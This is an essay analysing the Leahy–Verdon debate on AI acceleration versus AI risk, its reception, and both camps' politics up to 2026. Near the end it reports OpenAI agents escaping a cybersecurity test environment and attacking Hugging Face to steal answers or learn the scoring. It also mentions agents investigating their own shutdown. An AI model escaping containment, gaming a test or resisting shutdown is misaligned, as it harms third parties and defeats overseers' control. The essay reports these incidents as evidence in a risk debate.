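Leahy's next example was a disaster that would leave no chance to learn from it. Measurements of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that our space may be in a "false vacuum", a fairly stable state above the lowest possible energy, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If a tiny region anywhere fell into the lower state, the change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, with no warning. Physicists expect this to take enormously longer than the present age of the universe to happen naturally, and nobody knows how to trigger it. Leahy asked Verdon to suppose that someone had found a way, then asked whether the inventor should hide the design and what everyone else should do.

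The imaginary device has no benefits, no defence works against it, and one user could kill everyone with it. Anyone who would hide the design has accepted that wider access to technology is sometimes worse. They can still deny that AI resembles the device, and Leahy had not yet argued that it does.

Verdon answered with his own hypothetical, in which there are dangerous aliens. Presumably he meant that a civilisation that stayed small for safety would be helpless when they arrived, so caution can be fatal too.

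That is true, but it supports acceleration less than the device supports caution. The device is dangerous only if someone builds it, while aliens would come or not whatever humans do, and a delay matters only if they arrive during it. Suppose they are certain to come at some random moment in the next million years. A ten-year pause in AI would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaving humanity unready. Verdon's argument is much stronger if the aliens are replaced by a rival country, which might be only a year or two behind. The debate turned to war and global competition about half an hour later.

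### Growth against everything else

Verdon treated the growth of civilisation as the goal and seemed surprised that Leahy did not. Leahy said he valued happiness, friendship and puppies, and argued that someone who pursued only growth would eventually have to sacrifice all of those.

This is a version of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know until a school's survival depends on them. Teachers then drill pupils for the exam and find excuses to remove the weak ones. Energy use, e/acc's favourite measure of civilisation, has a similar problem. People in countries that use very little energy tend to die young, so more energy usually means better lives, but this link disappears among the countries that use the most. Qatar uses several times as much energy per person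 as Japan, and its people do not live longer.

Verdon said that e/acc was about maximising free energy, not entropy. Later in the debate, Leahy took this idea to its extreme and asked whether e/acc supporters should therefore want to collapse the false vacuum.

Leahy's question is a serious objection to one version of e/acc, even if it sounds unfair. The founders had appealed to the Crooks theorem, which makes no exception for processes that kill everybody. If the goal is to use up as much free energy as possible, the objection is fatal, because a collapsing vacuum might do that better than any civilisation could. Verdon's wording in the debate also allowed a different goal, a civilisation that keeps finding and using energy, which most e/acc supporters would recognise as their own. The objection doesn't affect that goal, since the collapse would be the worst possible outcome for it, leaving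 nobody to use any energy.

Any value can look mad when taken to the limit. If Leahy cared only about puppies, for example, nobody would grow food. But Leahy had named several values, which gave him a reason to stop before pursuing one at the expense of all the others. Verdon could have defended himself in the same way, and at one point he did acknowledge that growth and free energy were not his only ultimate values. That answers the charge, but if other things can outweigh growth, he has to say what they are and how much growth he would give up for them, and he can't work that out from physics.

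The extreme case is also a real concern for AI-risk advocates, because they expect a superintelligent machine to pursue whatever goal it has much further than any human would. They therefore worry about goals that work only in moderation.

### "Is" and "ought"

Verdon asked Leahy why he liked friendship, then answered his own question by saying that evolution had made humans like it. Leahy replied that Verdon was confusing "is" with "ought".

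The distinction comes from the philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that moral writers moved, without explanation, from describing how things are to describing how they ought to be. Facts alone can't establish a duty without some claim about what matters. Philosophers sometimes call this rule Hume's guillotine, and MLST lists it among the topics of the footage from the day of the debate.

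Verdon's remark about friendship only explains where a value came from, and the explanation is probably right. He would break the rule if he went on to conclude that people should value whatever evolution favours. Evolution favours leaving many descendants, yet a couple who use contraception are not making a mistake about their own values. The founders do take that step in their text when they tell people to follow the "will of the universe", so Leahy's complaint applies better to the doctrine than to Verdon's remark.

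A more careful version of Verdon's argument survives because it starts from a value Leahy already holds, and so doesn't break Hume's rule. Groups that refuse to grow tend to lose out to groups that don't, so anyone who wants friendship to exist in a thousand years should want to belong to a civilisation strong enough to protect it. But this version treats growth as a means of protecting friendship, so growth is worth having only as long as it doesn't threaten friendship.

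Under Hume's rule, Leahy can't derive the worth of friendship from facts any more than Verdon can derive the worth of growth. Leahy showed only that thermodynamics can't prove e/acc right. Some people may still prefer a universe full of busy machines, and others may still object to living in it or dying for it.

### Publishing the plans for a fighter jet

After an hour of philosophical discussion, Leahy asked whether anyone should open-source the blueprints of the F-16, an American fighter jet. Verdon asked where this was going, and Leahy said he was only testing his intuition. He then asked about an AI that could design an F-16. If the blueprints are too dangerous to publish, an AI that produces them for anyone who asks would seem at least as dangerous.

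The inference is sound, but the jet is a poor example. Someone with the drawings would still need an engine factory, special alloys, trained mechanics, a pilot and a runway, and governments that have all these can usually buy or design a fighter already. Leahy's argument is far stronger for something like a dangerous virus, where the materials are cheap and knowledge is a large part of the difficulty.

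The virus example also shows why the debate turned next to offence and defence. Guns in private hands rarely threaten a whole society, because a government can answer one citizen's gun with a hundred of its own. A virus is cheap to release, but every patient needs expensive care. Whether it is safe to spread a technology widely depends on whether it is more like a gun or a virus.

Verdon worried about a different attacker, the state. The day after the episode came out, he said in a Twitter Space transcribed by AlphaGrowth that governments and large companies would use powerful AI to steer what people think, and that citizens could resist only with AI of their own that nobody else controlled. He wanted the gap in power to stay "within a certain range", but did not demand perfect equality. He therefore opposed hardware that a government could switch off and rules that would make people register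 their graphics chips like guns.

Both men were arguing about how to defend people, Verdon from the most powerful user of AI and Leahy from the most reckless one. Releasing AI openly helps with Verdon's problem but makes Leahy's worse. Buterin proposed d/acc to address both.

### Who could be trusted to slow things down

Leahy and Verdon spent more of the debate on institutions than on anything else. Leahy argued that present-day civilisation cannot handle very powerful technology. "I just don't trust our institutions," he said, though he thought people could build better ones. He said that the world had twice come close to nuclear war and that a single person had prevented it each time. He probably meant Vasily Arkhipov, who refused to approve launching a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine in 1962, and Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false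 alarm.

Verdon also distrusted institutions but drew the opposite conclusion. In the AlphaGrowth Space, where he gave his reasons most fully, he argued that someone's power to intervene should match how much they can know. A programmer sees the effect of a change within seconds and can make thousands of small corrections, whereas a central bank watches a handful of statistics and moves one interest rate, and even then a sudden change can throw markets into chaos. He thought any rules from the top should be very light, though he did not want "total zero top down control".

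Verdon expected AI safety to come mainly from markets. Customers would not pay for a malicious AI, businesses would not let it near their systems, and without money it would have no chips to run on. He compared this to how people turned wolves into dogs. He also argued that large companies are already more intelligent than any individual, since nobody could design an Apple headset alone, and that trade and competition restrain them. He considered safety research the more dangerous activity because researchers deliberately look for harmful things. His example was Covid, which he believes came from a laboratory accident (the origin is disputed).

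The argument works for faults that customers can see. It is weaker where a product harms people other than the buyer, as leaded petrol did for decades while selling well. Selection by customers also rewards an AI for seeming trustworthy, even if it isn't. The dog comparison omits that taming wolves took thousands of years, during which a dangerous wolf could harm only a few people.

Leahy's position also has a problem, because if today's institutions are too incompetent to manage powerful AI, they may be too incompetent to restrain it. His best reply is that stopping AI development is simpler than steering it. The largest training runs need huge buildings full of rare chips, and a government can forbid those without understanding much about what goes on inside. But this would still take a great deal of power, and Verdon reasonably asked who would keep the people holding it in check. Leahy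 said he wanted better institutions than the existing ones, but that goal doesn't really answer the question.

Verdon argued that people should be free to choose whether to build new things or live in the woods. Leahy responded with an old joke that libertarians are like house cats, wholly dependent on a system they neither understand nor appreciate. A better reply would have been that someone living in the woods can avoid using AI but would still die in an accident that killed everyone.

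### Rolling the dice

Leahy made his central argument near the end of the debate. He said that if a civilisation keeps rolling dice, with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, "then eventually you roll death". He said he was not predicting that a particular invention would go wrong on a particular date.

Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the paper that alarmed bayeslord. He imagines inventions as balls that people draw from an urn and cannot put back. They have drawn many white balls, which are mostly beneficial, and some grey ones, which are mixed. They have not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks this has been luck. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, physicists would have discovered this before they could decide whether they wanted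 to know it.

Leahy also said that the world is not "ergodic", meaning that what happens on average across many players can differ from what happens to one player over time. If six people each play one round of Russian roulette, five of them survive on average. If one person plays six rounds, spinning the cylinder each time, the chance of surviving is about one in three. Humanity is a single player, so repeating a gamble that looks good on average can still be a bad choice.

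The strength of the argument depends on how the risk changes. Write *r*₁ for the risk of catastrophe on the first draw, *r*₂ for the risk on the second, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* draws is

$$S_n = (1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_n)$$

The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates. In Leahy's case, with a constant risk of 1% per draw, the chance of surviving 100 draws is about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero with further draws. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a tenth with each draw, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, the chance of survival levels off at about 90%, however long people go on drawing. If the risk rises by a tenth each time, because each invention is more powerful than the one before, the chance of surviving 20 draws is 56%, compared with 82% at a constant 1%.

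"Eventually you roll death" holds if the risk of each roll stays the same or grows, but fails if the risk falls fast enough. Leahy allowed for this when he spoke of removing the bad faces from the die, but he objected that e/acc had no plan for doing so. The argument also doesn't show that AI is one of the bad faces. That requires separate evidence about how hard very capable systems are to control, which Leahy and Verdon spent little time on.

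### Too early to act?

Verdon agreed that better policy and better institutions were worth pursuing ("we should do all that"), but said it was far too early. Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. Verdon could say only that it wasn't now, and Leahy, who was shouting by this point, told Verdon he didn't have a plan.

Verdon gave a fuller defence in the AlphaGrowth Space. He argued that nobody can prove a complicated system has no chance of doing something terrible, so a rule that halts development until someone has proved this would halt it for ever. He also said that nobody can write the whole plan in advance, but people can build, watch what happens and correct mistakes quickly, which is how engineers have made most dangerous machines safe. He added that rules written before anyone understands a technology may well fix the wrong problem.

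Watching and correcting works only if someone survives the mistake and there is enough warning to respond. If astronomers found a comet with a 10% chance of hitting Earth in 100 years, few people would wait to see how close it came, because a way of deflecting it might take decades to build. Similarly, if competent institutions for AI policy take ten years to set up and the first clear sign of danger comes two years before the disaster, anyone who waits for the sign will be ready eight years after the disaster. "Too early" can be a reasonable position, but only with some idea of what the sign would be and how long the response would take, and Verdon gave neither.

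### Common ground

Before the debate, Yudkowsky had doubted that he and Verdon had much to argue about. Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky thought they agreed on which actions would lead to which outcomes, and that Verdon simply liked the outcome. In the debate with Leahy, however, Verdon was milder than the manifesto, and much of their disagreement was factual: whether markets would weed out dangerous AI, whether a catastrophe would give any warning, and whether governments would abuse the power to prevent one.

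They agreed on much else. Both wanted civilisation to last and spread, and Leahy remarked on how similar their views of the world were. He also shared some of Verdon's physics. In footage from that day, according to MLST, he described life as a process that "rides entropy". Both accepted that there might be technologies nobody should be free to build. Both thought existing institutions were bad at their jobs and needed improving, but they disagreed over whether that had to happen before AI became much more powerful. Afterwards, both said it had been a good discussion.

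## How the debate was received, and the two camps up to 2026

Most of the long written verdicts on the debate came from LessWrong, where readers leaned towards Leahy before it began. They still disagreed about how he did. One thought he had been right about everything, while another begged him to leave debating to someone more qualified. E/acc supporters seem to have left mostly short comments on YouTube and Twitter, so Verdon's own reaction is the best guide to their view.

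Mowshowitz took detailed notes on all three hours and had the impression that Verdon's way of arguing kept changing. At times Verdon seemed a reasonable man whom Mowshowitz would happily work with, and he asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which had no good answers. At other times he made far more sweeping claims and then retreated to modest ones, sometimes switching back and forth several times. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this habit the "motte and bailey", after castles whose owners lived in the pleasant bailey and ran to the fortified motte when attacked. In Mowshowitz's view, Verdon did not argue in the debate as he does when tweeting as Beff Jezos.

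Verdon soon returned to Twitter, where he accused Leahy of grandstanding, invited Yudkowsky to debate him next, and resumed posting memes. Mowshowitz wrote that he was glad to have done the exercise once and saw no need to do it again.

### Did Leahy assume his conclusion?

The harshest review of Leahy came from a LessWrong user whose views fell between the two camps but were closer to e/acc in practice. The user thought AI might one day threaten everybody but was nowhere near doing so, and hoped to hear new arguments for slowing down. The user counted one, the argument about rolling dice, which Leahy took two hours and 40 minutes to reach.

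The viewer mainly complained that Leahy had assumed what he needed to prove. The dispute is over whether AI could kill everyone, and a thought experiment about a device certain to do so can't settle it. The viewer also thought that Leahy's habit of pushing a value to its extreme could discredit any value. By the same logic, someone whose goal is to stop AI should want humanity to die out, because nobody would be left to build it. The viewer called Leahy's behaviour "seriously embarrassing to the AI safety movement".

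Another user defended Leahy, answering the criticism almost point by point. The user argued that Leahy was discussing powerful technology in general, so the doomsday device was the topic. The user also thought the comparison with stopping AI failed. People who want to stop AI see it as a means of keeping everyone alive, so extinction would defeat their purpose, but Verdon had presented growth as the purpose itself, which leaves no further goal for judging when there has been enough of it.

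That is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't address the main complaint. Even if the debate was about dangerous technology in general, Leahy's AI policies depend on AI being dangerous.

Leahy later defended his method on Twitter. Many of his questions had the form "if X were true, would you accept Y?", and he said that people tend to hear this as a claim that X is true and reply that it isn't. His example was "if AGI were dangerous, should anyone open-source it?" He had debated more than one person who would release it even then. Evidence of danger can't change their minds about open source, so there is no point in presenting it. If the other person would hold back a dangerous AGI, their answer depends on whether AGI is dangerous, so that question is worth debating.

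Leahy's method of looking for the crux is sound, and it worked. Verdon eventually agreed that there might be technologies society should ban, so it was worth arguing with him about the danger of AI. But they then spent very little time on it. Leahy reasonably complained that an opponent who needs 20 minutes to answer a yes-or-no question can use up the available time. Still, he had three hours, and once he had his answer he went on to more hypotheticals instead of arguing about the danger of AI.

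Others judged the debate as a performance. One commenter thought that Verdon had won despite making much worse arguments, because he was a skilled propagandist and Leahy had let him set the tone. The commenter worried less about neutral viewers than about talented engineers on the edge of Verdon's following, and would have preferred to send someone like Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Leahy's defender asked for evidence, since applause from Verdon's fans on YouTube wasn't evidence of what anyone else thought. Nobody had polled the audience before and after the debate, so neither of them could show who had won.

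The Society Library, a non-profit that charts public disputes, made an argument map of the debate, a diagram that shows the claims and replies without the interruptions. On 21 April 2024, MLST released another 80 minutes of interviews from the day of the debate. They cover, among other topics, the fear that AI will widen the gap between the haves and the have-nots, one of the few worries that Leahy's and Verdon's supporters might have discussed calmly.

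### The remark about force

Leahy's thought experiment about a shot to the head started a separate quarrel. He used it to explain that a society has to set limits on competition. Verdon objected at the time but did not seem alarmed. Afterwards, on Twitter, he claimed that Leahy had been calling for violence, and he kept describing his opponents as future terrorists.

Mowshowitz checked the transcript and called this obvious nonsense. He took Leahy to be describing the ordinary social contract, in which people give up using force against each other and leave it to the state, so that rivals compete with words and products instead. On this reading, Leahy was arguing against violence, and a libertarian should agree with him, since no market works if companies can attack their competitors.

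Mowshowitz also thought the remark was a tactical mistake, as did the commenter who had defended Leahy on nearly everything else. The commenter found it rude to use a thought experiment that could sound like a veiled death threat against the other debater. They were right that it was a mistake, because Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* had already given e/acc supporters a line about bombing data centres, and Leahy could have made the same point with the example of a firm that burns down its rival's factory.

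### Leahy's campaign for a ban

Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. ControlAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, and has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. These figures measure only effort, and Congress had not passed a ban by December 2026.

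His message is much simpler than the call for better institutions he made in the debate. In August 2026 he argued that superintelligence should be illegal everywhere. *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026) quotes his central claim that superintelligence "is not a weapon or tool - it's an adversary". He says that any country that builds it will be destroyed, so it makes no difference who builds it first.

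This is Leahy's answer to the objection that a careful country would lose the race to a careless one. If the winner dies too, a ban is in every country's interest, and governments can want one without trusting each other. But they would have to believe him about the danger. A government that thought it could control a superintelligence would have a strong reason to sign the ban and cheat.

By then, Leahy also had better evidence than the false vacuum. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Ashby's summary of Leahy's account, the purpose was to steal the answers. METR, an independent evaluator, published a *Brief independent investigation* that August. It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and gave a slightly different explanation, that the main purpose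 seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

Either version comes close to a warning sign that Leahy's harshest reviewer had named two years earlier. The reviewer wrote that people would probably need to slow down if an AI told to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft instead hacked the computer it was running on. Leahy had asked Verdon to name such a sign, but Verdon never did.

In the Modern CTO Podcast episode *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, Leahy also discusses how ideas can spread and do harm like diseases. Verdon has said this about AI-risk advocates' ideas since 2023.

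### Verdon at Lighthaven

In June 2026 Verdon gave a long interview to the physicist Steve Hsu at Lighthaven, the rationalists' venue in Berkeley, during the Manifest conference. Hsu released it the following month on his podcast, Manifold. Hsu joked that they had barricaded the door against an army of doomers. Verdon said he had started e/acc as a counterweight to the only ideology he could find in the Bay Area, so that a thesis and an antithesis might produce a synthesis. "I think we're at that third part now," he said. He wanted to talk to AI-risk advocates and hear their challenges, though he also joked about asking them whether they had an anxiety disorder.

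His main argument was that people who dwell on doom help bring it about. He called this "hyperstition", meaning a belief that makes itself come true. Drawing on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, he said that brains predict the world and then act to make it fit the prediction. Researchers who study the worst possible viruses may let one escape. A company that trains its model in cyberattacks may end up with a weapon it can't control. And if AI systems ever want to survive, people who talk about bombing data centres will have given them a reason to fight.

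This argument has some merit. One of the interviewers mentioned that Sam Altman had given Yudkowsky some credit for the rise of AI, and that people at the venue regretted having helped to speed it up. But most of Verdon's examples are of people who made something dangerous, so they give little support to his advice to stop thinking about danger. Air travel became safe because investigators thought carefully about crashes. Verdon doesn't follow the advice himself. When Hsu asked what his nightmare was, he said he almost didn't want to think about it in case he gave anyone ideas, and then described a world government whose single AI manipulates the whole population.

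That nightmare is still his chief concern. He said the greatest danger was a huge gap in AI power, because the stronger side could predict the weaker side well enough to control it. He still wants to spread AI as widely as possible, and he sees open source as an imperfect way to do it. He would not support a pause even if the United States and China agreed on one, because he expects they would keep developing AI in secret.

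Verdon was less worried about the machines. He said current systems have little or no interest in their own survival, since each one starts up, reads some notes, does a bit of work and shuts down, but he accepted that this might change. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary post about the book of the same name, cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's account of that summer's events at OpenAI, in which groups of agents systematically investigated their own mortality. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien are hardly neutral, and an agent can investigate its shutdown without minding it, but "little or no interest" was already a risky description in the month Verdon gave it.

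Verdon said his views on central control had softened from wanting none to thinking some balance was important. He had already said much the same in February 2024, so the change is smaller than it sounds. He also allowed that there might be some regulation of AI, but only after people had worked out how the technology behaves. He had told Leahy in 2024 that it was far too early to regulate, and he still thought so more than two years later.

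Jezos seems to have regressed on values since the debate, where he acknowledged that growth and free energy were not his only ultimate values. At Lighthaven he proposed a measure that multiplies the power a civilisation uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt, and he called increasing it "the ultimate good". Extropic hopes to raise the intelligence per watt, and he spoke of getting 10,000 times more. He dismissed suffering as a measure because physics gives it no objective definition, but the same is true of "good", so Leahy's objection about deriving "ought" from "is" still stands.

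Verdon described Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character". He said that Twitter's algorithm drives opinion to two extremes, so even if his own views lay somewhere between safety and unrestrained acceleration, he needed to take the position exactly opposite the dominant one. He defended the character's style as a way to maximise memetic fitness. He reasoned that policy follows opinion, so he was fighting for space in people's minds, and he said his side had won, "at least for now".

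In 2023, bayeslord insisted that the founders only polished messages they already believed, but Verdon later said he chose Jezos's position by looking at where his opponents stood. This may explain why Verdon seemed to Mowshowitz like several different people, and it leaves readers unsure which claims Verdon would defend as his own. Verdon also remained combative at times, posting in November 2026 that the Democratic Party was allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States.

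### "Decel" and "doomer" go to Washington

The writer Alexey Guzey had forecast that e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024, but it was still around. That December, in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon talked for well over an hour about e/acc, the coming second Trump administration and a "Second Amendment for AI". He explained more fully at Lighthaven that he wants a right to own the computers that run AI, like the right to bear arms, so that no government can keep the computers for itself. He would also extend the First Amendment's protection of speech to what machines write.

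Mathur (2026) wrote in *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, that e/acc was back at the front of the argument over AI safety by the autumn of 2026. Mathur wrongly credits Andreessen with launching the movement alongside Verdon, an easy mistake now that the investors are much better known than bayeslord. On 16 September, according to Mathur, an account linked to the US Department of War posted a picture of Trump, captioned with a promise that the country "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Five years earlier, a few lonely engineers had mocked effective altruists late at night to pass the time.

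404 Media, by contrast, argued that technology companies had backed Trump to get acceleration and got a "decel" president instead, and that the accelerationists had only themselves to blame. On AI, there is evidence for both views. Verdon told Hsu that the administration's AI policy had been good so far and leaned towards deregulation. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

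The e/acc founders had warned about officials with that kind of power, but Verdon mostly blamed Anthropic for bringing the trouble on itself by training a model for cyberattacks. He also thought the government would not have stepped in if OpenAI and xAI had equally strong models. The second point fits his case for spreading AI power, but it doesn't explain why an accelerationist should be comfortable with a government that can switch off a product.

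The two camps were also funding election campaigns. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while AI-safety PACs had become a major source of campaign money. One quarter without donations would not exhaust a fund that size, but few people in 2023 would have expected the "decels" to compete with Andreessen's firm in campaign finance. They also report that the administration's new Super Intelligence Force had commissioned a study of AI risks, including the control of models, which was the sort of study effective altruists had requested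 for years.

The label "doomer" was also getting harder to apply. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, calls this "AI doomsaying", but Coxon had been building the technology and Hubinger still was. Franzen is more afraid that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others, which is close to Verdon's greatest fear. Many people outside both camps share that fear.

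The AI-risk advocates had also gathered allies who share no single position on technology or politics. Yudkowsky and colleagues list Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio among those who praised the book, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026.

Verdon had once backed out of a debate with the director of the Center for AI Safety. On 18 November 2026 the Center organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

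The accelerationists who signed may not have wanted Anthropic to slow down. Verdon had complained at Lighthaven that Anthropic was obsessed with building a single dominant AI, and someone who agreed with him could oppose its winning the race without wanting the race to stop. Verdon also saw Anthropic as a creation of the doomers, though some of the best-known AI-risk advocates were now campaigning against it.
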